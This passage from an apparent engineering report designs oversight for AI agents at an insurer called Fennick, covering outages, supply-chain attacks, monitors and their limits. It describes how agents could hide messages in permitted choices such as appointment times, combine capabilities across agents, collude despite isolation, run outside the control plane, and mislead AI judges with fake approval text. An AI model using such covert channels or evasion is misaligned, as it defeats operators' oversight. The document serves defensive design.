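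Cells also have to receive their data separately. Each of Google's regions had its own copy of Service Control, but the same faulty policy reached all of them within seconds. Fennick should roll out its rules and price lists in stages, as carefully as its software.

Even a slow rollout can miss a fault that appears only under unusual conditions. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November 2026 because of a bug in an update that had begun rolling out in July and had run worldwide for more than three months. Spiker (2026) reports in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* that heavier traffic and reduced capacity exposed the bug, and that more than 80% of the servers in a key network gateway stopped responding. Microsoft had tested the update on less powerful machines, where the bug did less harm. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, according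 to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Fennick should therefore also test changes at peak load, on its largest machines and with some of them switched off.

Limiting the rate of changes can reduce the damage from faults that testing misses. Cloudflare plans to automatically block changes that remove too many addresses too quickly. Fennick's plane could similarly require a person's confirmation before deleting more than two agents' records in an hour.

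### Emergency access and emergency stops

OpenAI's engineers knew what to fix but were locked out, so the company promised to build emergency access that would work in any circumstances. Cloudflare had a similar problem because its staff reached its systems through the company's own security products. It has since built backup logins for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026.

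Fennick needs a second network connection, a copy of the instructions and phone numbers outside the system, and an administrator login that does not depend on its usual login server. Because an attacker would want this access too, each use should set off an alarm and require two people, and staff should replace the credentials afterwards.

A standby control plane can itself cause an outage. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) describes how services at a backup site of Workday, which runs payroll and personnel software, unexpectedly wrote to the live databases and left them inconsistent. Fennick's standby should not have write permission until staff confirm that the main plane has stopped.

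Emergency stops have to skip the staged rollout, because Fennick cannot wait 90 minutes to stop an agent that is paying a thief. But a stop that takes effect everywhere at once can also fail everywhere at once. In December 2025, Cloudflare engineers used a global kill switch to disable an internal testing tool, triggering a bug that caused errors across the network, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* explains. Fennick should make its stop command as simple as possible, allow it only to remove permissions, and try it every week on a test agent in each cell so that it has been tested before an emergency.

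### Failing open or closed

When an enforcement point cannot get a decision because the policy engine is down or the rules are unreadable, it can refuse the action (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). Cloudflare first tries the last good configuration. If none is available, it fails open or closed depending on what engineers chose for that case. After the June 2025 outage, Google decided that Service Control should fail open. That is reasonable for a quota check, because letting a few customers exceed their quotas does less harm than cutting off service to all customers.

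Fennick's choice should depend on what happens if the missing decision would have been "no":

| Action | When the check is unavailable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Look up a repair price** | Allow | A mistake costs almost nothing |
| **Use model A within a department's budget** | Allow for up to an hour, then refuse | Fennick can correct overspending later |
| **Send a file to model B or C** | Use the last good data rules; without them, refuse | Nobody can recall personal data |
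| **Pay a garage** | Hold the payment | The money may be lost |
| **Change the rules or permissions** | Refuse, except through emergency access | A bad rule affects every later decision |
| **Send a tow truck** | Hand the call to an employee | Refusing could leave a driver in danger |

Failing open lets anyone who can overload the policy engine take an action it would have blocked. Failing closed lets the same person halt the work instead, but Fennick should accept that delay for payments.

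Engineers also have to define what counts as a failure. AWS had designed its support website to skip an account check if the check failed. During the October outage, the check returned wrong answers instead of errors, so the website relied on them and locked out legitimate customers. Fennick's gateway should treat an answer with missing fields the same way it treats no answer.

### The gateway's share of the downtime

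A gateway in front of a supplier adds something else that can fail. Suppose the supplier works 99.5% of the time and the gateway 99.9%, and a request needs both:

0.995 × 0.999 ≈ 0.994

With two suppliers that fail independently, both are down only 0.5% × 0.5% of the time, or 0.0025%. The requests still pass through one gateway:

(1 − 0.005²) × 0.999 ≈ 0.999

| Arrangement | Availability | Downtime a year |
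|---|---|---|
| **One supplier, no gateway** | 99.5% | 44 hours |
| **One supplier behind the gateway** | 99.4% | 53 hours |
| **Two independent suppliers behind the gateway** | 99.9% | 9 hours |
| **The same, but a tenth of each supplier's downtime is shared** | 99.85% | 13 hours |

In the third arrangement, the suppliers cause about 13 minutes of downtime a year and the gateway causes almost all the rest. A third supplier would reduce downtime very little, so Fennick should spend the money on a more reliable gateway. The calculations also assume that failover is instant and that either model can do the work. Files with personal data have to go to model A, so a second outside supplier doesn't reduce downtime for them.

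A gateway's own dependencies can bring it down. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway package that connects programs to many model suppliers. LiteLLM (2026) describes a fault that appeared in April when the gateway's database became unreachable. The gateway typically froze for 30 to 120 seconds while it tried to reconnect. Kubernetes' health checks timed out, so Kubernetes killed the gateway, and a brief database problem became a full outage.

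### Suppliers that fail together

If just a tenth of each supplier's downtime is shared, as the last row of the table assumes, the time when both are down rises from 13 minutes a year to more than four and a half hours.

Models B and C may depend on the same company. They could run in the same cloud region, or their suppliers could use the same service for logins or DNS. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists both OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected by Microsoft's November outage. This shows that competitors can share a supplier, though it does not mean that their models went down.

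A failure can also overload the replacement. In October 2026, a cable fault cut the power to one of the three zones in Google's London region. Google Cloud (2026) reports that customers' work moved to the other two zones and filled them, and that some regional services kept sending requests to components in the failed zone. If model B fails, many of its customers may turn to model C at once. Fennick should reserve capacity with C or decide which requests can wait.

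Identical backups can fail for the same reason. The London site had two controllers for starting its generators, but both ran the same logic. Both detected voltage on a disconnected power line, so neither started the generators. Two copies of Fennick's gateway would likewise protect against a broken machine but not against a bad rule that both copies apply.

Finally, a supplier's failure can spread to the gateway. In September 2026, a LiteLLM customer's model supplier kept failing while the gateway's cache was unreachable. A bug made the record of failed attempts roughly double with each retry, until one process was using 61 gigabytes of memory. The operating system killed dozens of processes, and thousands of requests failed. The multiplication above assumes that one failure does not cause another. Fennick can make such chain reactions less likely by limiting each request's retries and memory.

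### Poisoned packages

A gateway also attracts attackers because it holds many keys. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a campaign that had begun five days earlier with the compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the Trivy compromise exposed a token that let the attackers publish LiteLLM releases. The malware searched each infected machine for credentials and sent them to the attackers.

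PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and a total exposure of 2 hours and 32 minutes. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) puts the exposure at only about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because it comes with a breakdown of the steps from upload to quarantine. PyPI also estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version.

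LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger checks, as its *Security Update* (2026) describes. On 21 October, that process built, signed and published another malicious version, which stole credentials and loaded tools for controlling the machine remotely. A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid, because a signature shows who released a package, not whether the code is safe. LiteLLM has since stopped signing with a stored key. This makes the key harder to steal but would not stop a compromised release process from signing malware.

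PyPI recommends lock files, which list the fingerprint of every package, and a waiting period, such as three days, before installing a new version. Either would have protected an existing Fennick gateway from both attacks, because PyPI quarantined the March versions within hours and LiteLLM withdrew the October version the same day. A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, so some update tools exempt those fixes. The waiting period works only if somebody else installs or examines new versions early enough to discover the malware.

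Fennick should also limit what a compromised gateway could steal. It can keep the model suppliers' keys on one gateway and the payment credentials on another, and let each gateway connect only to its own targets. If Fennick installs a malicious version, it should assume the attacker has every credential on that machine and replace them all.

### Stolen administrator rights and insiders

He and Yu's guarantees for single-use grants depend on an honest issuer and policy administrator, and so does every limit in Fennick's plane. An attacker with an administrator's login could allow payments to any account. Fennick checks each payment against the garage's account on record, so an employee who edits that record could redirect the money without changing a rule, which would be harder to notice.

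Fennick can divide these powers so that no single person or login holds them all:

| Power | Who has it | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| **Write rules** | Claims and compliance staff | Put the rules into effect |
| **Put rules into effect** | Two platform engineers together | Sign grants |
| **Sign grants** | A separate service | Change the rules |
| **Hold outside fingerprints of the log** | The auditor | Change anything in the plane |
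| **Stop an agent** | Any operator on duty | Restart it or widen its permissions |

Stopping an agent requires only one person because delay is dangerous, but restarting it should require two. A malicious operator could still halt Fennick's work, but colleagues would notice and could usually reverse the damage.

The roles have to be separated in the software as well as in the job descriptions. He and Yu point out that roles running in the same process are all exposed if that process is compromised. An engineer who can install new software alone on the server that counts approvals can bypass two-person approval, so installing software there must also require two people. Each approver should use a separate device and see the exact change that will take effect. Changes to a garage's bank details also need a second person, and perhaps a day's wait and a call to the garage on the number already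 on file.

Two people can collude, and busy colleagues may approve each other's changes out of habit. Fennick could choose the second approver at random from another team and have the auditor review a sample of changes every month.

Keys need similar protection. A hardware security module is a device that stores a key and signs data on request but never releases the key. An attacker who takes over the grant service can request signatures while in control, but cannot copy the key and keep signing after Fennick regains the server. The module should limit the number of signatures per minute and keep its own count, which staff can compare with the log. Fennick can keep a second key offline in a safe and use it only to approve replacement signing keys.

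### Signature schemes that can be replaced

If the mathematics behind a signature scheme fails, an attacker could forge grants, tokens, certificates and attestation reports without stealing a key, so replacing keys does not help. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer US post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both now plan to move to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

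Newer schemes can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed for the post-quantum era. No production system was affected. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check a complete attack like this one by running the code, while subtler improvements often need expert review. Fennick cannot check the December findings at all while the methods are secret. It therefore needs to be able to change schemes on short notice, whichever one turns out to be weak:

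1. **List every use.** The inventory should record which scheme protects each grant, token, certificate, software package and log.
2. **Name the scheme in each signature.** The receiver decides which schemes it accepts. If it trusted the sender's choice, an attacker could pick the weakest.
3. **Sign twice during the change.** Each grant carries an old and a new signature, and updated receivers require both. A forger then has to break both schemes.
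4. **Withdraw the old scheme.** Once every receiver has been updated, Fennick removes the old scheme from the accepted lists, one cell at a time.
5. **Protect old records.** Before the old scheme becomes unsafe, Fennick signs the latest fingerprint of its log with the new one and sends it to the auditor.

Fennick should rehearse the change, because new signatures may be too long for a database field or a message header. Short-lived tokens are easy to replace, since the old ones expire within minutes. Keys built into chips are much harder to replace, and Fennick may have to stop relying on a chip's attestation if the maker cannot update it.

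### Depending on one vendor

Fennick could buy its whole control plane from one vendor and avoid much of this work. The vendor would have a larger security team than an insurer can afford, but it would also be a new single point of failure, because one faulty update could stop Fennick and every other customer at the same time.

The vendor would also gain power over Fennick. It could see which agents Fennick uses and what they do, and if it sells models, it could steer requests towards them. It could raise prices once Fennick's rules and records existed only in its format. Its administrators would have insider access, though Fennick had not hired them. The vendor might also be forced to cut Fennick off. Cruzes notes that export controls and sanctions already let outside parties restrict access to computing.

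If Fennick ran an open-source plane itself, it would still depend on others, as LiteLLM's users discovered. Fennick could choose when to install an update and could keep an old version running, but only if it employed people who could maintain the software.

If Fennick buys a plane from a vendor, it should keep a few parts under its control. The payment gateway and the hardware module that signs grants can stay in Fennick's own hall, so the vendor cannot authorise a payment alone. Each night, Fennick can export its rules, inventory and log in a format that other software can read. The contract should require notice before updates, price rises and termination. Once a year, Fennick can disconnect one cell from the vendor for a day and run it from the exported copy. This test will show staff which functions they cannot yet replace.

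## Stating which oversight properties are guaranteed and testing them

Whether Fennick runs its control plane itself or buys it from a vendor, its board and auditor will want to know what they can rely on. It would be most useful to give them a list of oversight properties, which state what the operators can always see, limit or stop, and the assumptions behind each one. Some properties the board would like cannot go on the list, because no component that checks an agent's actions could enforce them. Before AI agents existed, computer scientists had already worked out much of what such a component can and cannot enforce.

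### Rules that a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that observe a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a rule. Anderson's reference monitor and ordinary firewalls are examples. Such a monitor has information only about the current run so far. It cannot allow a bad step on the chance that a later one will repair the damage, and it needs a definite moment at which to halt the program.

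Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which have the form "this never happens". One such property forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs just two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program reads a file, and halts the program if it then tries to send anything. Fennick's ban on emailing a garage after reading a medical report works the same way.

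A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for example that every claimant eventually gets an answer. However long a claimant has waited, the answer might still come, so the wait never becomes long enough that the monitor should halt the agent, and halting it would only make an answer less likely.

A deadline turns this into a safety property, because a promise to answer within ten days has definitely failed on the eleventh. The monitor still cannot enforce the deadline, because stopping the agent does not stop time from passing. As Schneider points out, the monitor could enforce a limit counted in steps, such as at most 50 other actions on a claim before the agent answers. To meet the ten-day deadline, Fennick needs someone to do the work when the agent does not, so a timer could pass the claim to an employee on day eight.

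The monitor must also be able to recognise a forbidden step. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives three rules for an assistant that handles email and payments:

- never pay one recipient more than a fixed sum per day
- send nothing after the user has revoked access
- never email personal data to an address that is not on the approved list

A program can check the first two with a counter and a stored flag. The third depends on whether a text contains personal data, and if an AI model judges that, Fennick gets an error rate instead of a guarantee. Ray had 23 models judge 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. When Ray set one of the better judges to miss at most 10% of the attacks, it blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. The small sample made this result worse, because the method had only 17 or 18 attacks for setting each threshold. Judges are also easy to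 mislead. Adding a short text about an administrator's prior approval raised the share of missed attacks by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges.

### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress actions and insert them later. The monitor reports to the program that an action succeeded, holds the action back, and carries it out once the whole sequence is acceptable. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

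Suppose Fennick requires an entry in its accounts for every payment, and the agent writes the entry after paying. A monitor that can only halt the agent would have to let the payment through with no guarantee that the entry will follow. A monitor that can delay actions holds the payment until the agent submits the entry, then releases both. This guarantees that every payment has an entry, but not that the garage gets paid, because the agent may never submit the entry.

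The method fails when the agent needs the real result of an action before it can continue. As Ligatti and colleagues note, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. If Fennick's accounts entry had to contain the bank's confirmation number, the gateway could not hold the payment until the entry existed.

### Rules that compare several runs

Some rules concern what an agent would have done in other circumstances. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call these rules hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of a system's possible runs, so one run is not enough to judge it. The main example is limits on information flow, which require that secret information has no effect on what an outsider can observe.

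*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the free slots are the same, but the meeting is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is acceptable on its own because both slots are free. Only comparing the two runs shows that the reason for the meeting may have influenced the offer.

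A monitor that observes one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this kind, because each run on its own complies with the rule. Pandey and colleagues asked nine AI models to judge the assistant's steps individually, in 30 trials each. Eight never objected. The ninth objected in three trials, which was not clearly more often than it objected to a harmless version. When the models could compare both runs, eight of the nine detected the problem every time, and the other detected it in 17 of 30 trials.

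Fennick could block every message that an agent sends after reading sensitive data, though most of the blocked messages would be harmless. It could instead run a copy of the agent twice, changing only the secret, and compare the results. Withholding the secret is simpler where possible. For example, if the assistant receives only a list of free slots, the reason for a meeting cannot influence the times it offers.

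Information-flow rules can also break when an operator restricts a program, which never happens with safety properties. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version restricted to always output the secret does nothing the original could not do, but it reveals the secret. Fennick should therefore repeat its comparison after every change to an agent, including changes that only remove options.

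### Which norms belong at run time

A company's rules for AI often come from laws, standards and ethical principles, which nobody wrote with monitors in mind. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes four tests for deciding whether to enforce a norm while the agent is working. The control plane must be able to observe the event beforehand, the rule must give a determinate answer, the work must tolerate an interruption, and a later correction must come too late. Applied to Fennick, they give these results:

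| Norm | Observable beforehand | Determinate | Tolerable to interrupt | Too late to fix afterwards | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay garages only at the account on record** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | At the gateway |
| **Send no claims files to outside models** | Yes, from the file's source | Yes | Yes | Yes | At the gateway |
| **Send tow trucks only to insured drivers** | Yes | Yes | No, a driver may be in danger | No, Fennick can send a bill | In a check the next day |
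| **Treat claimants fairly** | No, unfairness may appear only across many claims | No | Depends on the claim | Partly, since Fennick can reopen claims | In design, audits and appeals |

Koch gives the example of a purchasing agent. Run-time enforcement suits the rules that the agent may order only from approved vendors and that a person must approve orders above €5,000. It does not suit a requirement to rank suppliers fairly, because no fixed check can express fairness without oversimplifying it. If Fennick replaced "treat claimants fairly" with "refuse the same share of claims in every postcode", the gateway could enforce the rule, but it might refuse valid claims to meet the quota. Koch calls the tests heuristic and has not tried them in a company, so they are best used as questions for a design review.

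### Guarantees with conditions

Fennick can put five properties on its list, using figures from the earlier examples:

| Property | Assumptions | Test |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard budget:** model calls never cost more than $1,000 a day | The ledger hands out each dollar once; every gateway copy reserves the highest possible cost of a call; no agent has its own key | Cut the gateway copies off from the ledger at full load, then compare the suppliers' bills with the cap |
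| **No dispatch without a grant:** the bank receives no payment request that lacks a matching grant | Nobody can forge a signature or take over the grant service; every route to the bank passes through the gateway | Try every route with no grant, an expired grant and an altered one |
| **Single use:** at most one attempt can claim each allowance | All gateways update one lasting record, in one indivisible operation; nobody restores an older copy | Send many identical requests at once while machines in the store crash |
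| **Bounded stop time:** 305 seconds after a stop order, no receiver accepts the agent's requests | The order arrives within 5 seconds; tokens last at most 300 seconds, including any exchanged ones; receivers' clocks are right | Stop a test agent that keeps sending requests, and time the last one that succeeds |
| **Complete record:** the log has an entry for every call that the gateway sends | The gateway saves the entry before it sends the call; the storage keeps everything it has confirmed | Crash the gateway at random moments and compare its log with the receivers' logs |

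All five properties also depend on the trusted core (or trusted computing base), the components that must not be compromised if the guarantees are to hold. At Fennick, it includes the rules, the grant service, the authorization server, the gateways, the ledger and the stores behind them. An attacker who controls part of it can break at least one property.

The stop time runs from when somebody gives the order. The 335 seconds calculated earlier also included 30 seconds for monitoring to detect the problem, but Fennick cannot guarantee detection, because an agent may do harm without triggering an alert.

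No monitor can enforce even the 305-second limit alone, because it is a promise about time. If the link to the authorization server fails, the stop order never arrives and the agent keeps renewing its tokens. Fennick can avoid this by making "stop" the default. Every second, its operations room sends the server a signed list of the agents that may continue, and the server renews a token only if the agent is on a list less than five seconds old. To stop an agent, staff take it off the list. If the link fails, every agent stops within 305 seconds. The server now enforces a safety property, "no renewal without a recent list", but an ordinary network fault can halt all of Fennick's agents.

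### Properties that no control plane can promise

| Property | Why Fennick cannot guarantee it | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Good intent** | The plane checks what agents do, not why they do it | Narrow permissions that are safe whatever the agent's aims |
| **A sound policy** | The plane carries out a bad rule as exactly as a good one | A second reviewer; a trial of new rules on old claims |
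| **No harm from permitted actions** | A letter can pass every check and still mislead a customer | Low limits, random reviews, actions that staff can reverse |
| **No hidden signalling** | Agents can hide messages in choices they are allowed to make | Fewer free choices; comparisons between runs |
| **Honest suppliers** | Even attestation covers only the software that a machine has loaded | Random checks, audits, penalties |
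| **Nothing running outside the plane** | The plane has no record of an agent that never contacts it | Control over logins and data |

Tallam acknowledges that the five-plane architecture governs the actions an agent takes on someone's behalf, not the model's behaviour. A valid grant can also authorise harm, as He and Yu's permissive policy showed.

There is also a mathematical reason not to promise that an agent will never do harm. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that can run any program. It first runs a harmless program P and, if P ever finishes, runs a harmful program Q. Predicting whether this agent will do harm requires knowing whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. Fixed limits on the agent's memory and running time make a prediction possible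 in principle, but the calculation can still be too long to carry out.

The result applies to exact predictions about all possible agents. If the claims agent cannot run its own code and the gateway accepts only six kinds of request, Fennick does not have to predict what the agent will do. However, the gateway will also refuse some useful work that the agent could have done with its own code.

An agent can send hidden signals with very little freedom of choice. Suppose the claims agent books garage appointments and can choose any of eight free times. Each choice can carry three bits, because 2³ = 8. A seven-digit policy number fits in 24 bits, so eight appointments are enough to pass one to a garage that knows the code. Every booking would be valid, and the log would record them all without revealing the message. If a fixed program always picked the earliest free time, the agent could not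 signal through its choice of time, but it might still do so through the wording or timing of its messages.

### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Suppose one agent can update garages' bank details but cannot pay anyone, and another can pay any account on record but cannot change the record. Neither could send money to a thief on its own, but together they could. *Safety is Non-Compositional*, a March 2026 paper, proves that two agents that each cannot reach a forbidden goal may reach it by combining their abilities. The smallest case involves three capabilities, one of which requires both of the others. A diagram that links capabilities only in pairs cannot represent this requirement, so a review based on one would miss the danger.

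Schneider showed that when several monitors run together, all of their rules hold. But enforcing a rule on each agent does not enforce it on the group. If each of the 40 agents may enter claims worth €20,000 a day, together they may enter €800,000. Fennick needs a separate limit on the total, which every gateway must check against a shared record. The two agents that each had permission to drain a node also needed a shared limit.

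The same problem can arise within one agent's work. Pandey and colleagues gave a small open model a calendar task in which the user had agreed to disclose only a limited amount of information. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent's total disclosures exceeded the limit, although each action was permitted. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, 20 runs still failed, which is not a clear improvement. With a guard that added up the disclosures, no runs failed and no harmless runs were blocked. Another model never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the need for such a guard also depends on the model.

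A group of agents may also review less reliably than its size suggests. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that a group's decision can change with the order in which models speak, and that early judgments spread whether or not they are correct. Suppose three agents review claims for fraud, and each would miss 10% of frauds on its own. All three would miss only 0.1% if their errors were independent, but the group would miss 10% if the second and third agents just agreed with the first. Fennick should have each agent decide before it receives the others' answers, and measure how often they make the same mistakes.

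Agents can also work together without anyone planning it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated and acted together. Anyone listing a system's guarantees should therefore not assume that its agents are independent just because it was designed to keep them apart.

### Agents outside the plane

An employee who finds the gateway too slow could rent a few GPUs, download a model and run an agent that Fennick knows nothing about. A contractor or an attacker could do the same. Model quality is no longer much of an obstacle, because several companies publish capable models that anyone can download. Running a downloaded model doesn't require an account with a supplier, so no supplier can block the user or send Fennick a bill that would reveal the agent.

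Fennick's budget and stop-time guarantees cover only agents that use the control plane. "No dispatch without a grant" can also cover other agents, because it protects the bank's interface regardless of who sends the request. If the bank accepts payments only from Fennick's gateway, an unknown agent cannot pay a garage, however capable its model is. Fennick should therefore attach its most important guarantees to payment systems and databases rather than to agents.

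Data is harder to protect, because the unknown agent can use the employee's login to read any claims files the employee may read. Fennick can limit how many files one login may open in an hour and look for machines in its own hall that draw power while the scheduler lists them as idle. Neither measure would detect an agent on a home computer that works from a few copied files. Approving new agents quickly may help more, because employees would have less reason to avoid the control plane.

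### What a run of successful tests is worth

If a property fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures, at 95% confidence. This rate is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

In He and Yu's tests of KedgeFlow, the 6,560 attempts involved only 82 allowances. The question is whether an allowance can work twice, so each allowance counts as one trial:

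3 ÷ 82 ≈ 3.7%

If Fennick made 500 payments a day, a failure rate of 3.7% would leave about 18 open to double use. To show by testing alone that the rate is below one in a million, He and Yu would have needed to test three million allowances without a failure. Confidence in KedgeFlow's single-use property therefore has to come mainly from its proof. Tests are more useful for checking the proof's assumptions, such as that the shared record survives a crash.

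The same arithmetic applies to tests of an agent's behaviour. Pandey and colleagues found no leaks in 80 scheduling trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is consistent with a leak rate of up to 3.7%. There is no proof that the model won't leak, so Fennick would have to plan for that rate or run more trials.

### Checking the assumptions

**An inventory of routes.** Schneider warned that a rule about sending messages works only if whoever writes it has identified every way to send one, including some "buried deep within the bowels of the target". For each protected effect, such as money leaving Fennick's bank account, staff should list everyone and everything that can cause it. He and Yu name direct interfaces, command-line logins, remote sessions, child agents, administrators' programs and inherited tokens as possible routes. Starting at the target is best because the bank can list every active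 credential, including those Fennick has forgotten. Staff then try each route without a grant. He and Yu's mock target refused all three direct routes they tested, but a real company will have many more. Fennick should repeat the exercise whenever it adds a system or an administrator.

**Fault injection.** Here engineers deliberately break parts of a test system. From their code, He and Yu identified five intervals in which a crash would leave a request unfinished:

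1. after the gateway claims the allowance but before it obtains a credential
2. after it obtains the credential but before the final authorisation
3. after the authorisation but before it contacts the target
4. after it contacts the target but before it learns the result
5. after it learns the result but before it saves it

They did not test these crashes, so Fennick should, using a mock bank. After each restart, the allowance should still count as used, the bank should have received at most one payment, and the open case should appear on an employee's list. Fennick should also disconnect most copies of the store and check that new payments stop. It should also test restoring last night's backup. The backup will contain allowances that agents have since used, so the recovery procedure has to cancel them before the gateways restart.

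**Stop drills.** The rehearsals described earlier show whether a half-finished claim ends in a safe state. To check the stop time, Fennick needs an uncooperative test agent that keeps sending harmless requests, asking for new tokens and starting child agents while staff record when the last request succeeds. Even if twenty drills all stopped the agent within 305 seconds, the results would still be compatible with a late stop in up to 15% of cases. Drills are more useful because they can reveal faults that break the guarantee's assumptions, such as a receiver that ignores expiry times or a slow clock.

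One tool for formal verification is a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified model of a system can reach. Suppose two gateways handle the same grant, and each reads whether the allowance is unused, then marks it as used. These four operations can happen in six different orders. In four of them, both gateways read "unused" before either writes "used", so both accept the grant. An ordinary test might never hit those orders, because the gap between reading and writing may last only microseconds, but a model checker tries them all. If each gateway reads and writes in one indivisible operation, only two orders remain, and both are safe.

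Engineers already verify the designs of industrial systems with tools for TLA, a language for describing such systems. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* extends this verification to many information-flow rules by examining copies of the design together. Fennick can use this method to check a rule that no monitor of single runs can enforce, at least for components that follow a fixed design. A language model is far too large and irregular to check this way.

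The rules should stay simple enough to check. Ray proved that software can analyse a useful set of rules, including spending caps and bans that follow a revocation. But if rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can always determine whether a rule will ever block anything.

A proof also covers only what its model includes. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) checks its formal core with the proof checker Lean, but does not prove that a real installation intercepts every relevant action. *Agenra* goes further, because its proofs cover the same Lean functions that check each call in use. It still relies on unproved Python code to translate the policy and on tools doing only what their descriptions list. Its proofs also assume that calls arrive one at a time. Fennick, with 20 copies of its gateway, would break that assumption unless it put the calls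 in order first.

Fennick also has to repeat these checks when it changes a rule, even if the change seems to loosen it. *Agenra* gives an example that adapts easily to payments. Suppose an agent has one permission to pay garage B once and another to pay garage A once, and the gateway uses the first permission that fits. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either garage. If the agent pays A first, it uses up the wider permission and can no longer pay B, although it can now pay A twice.
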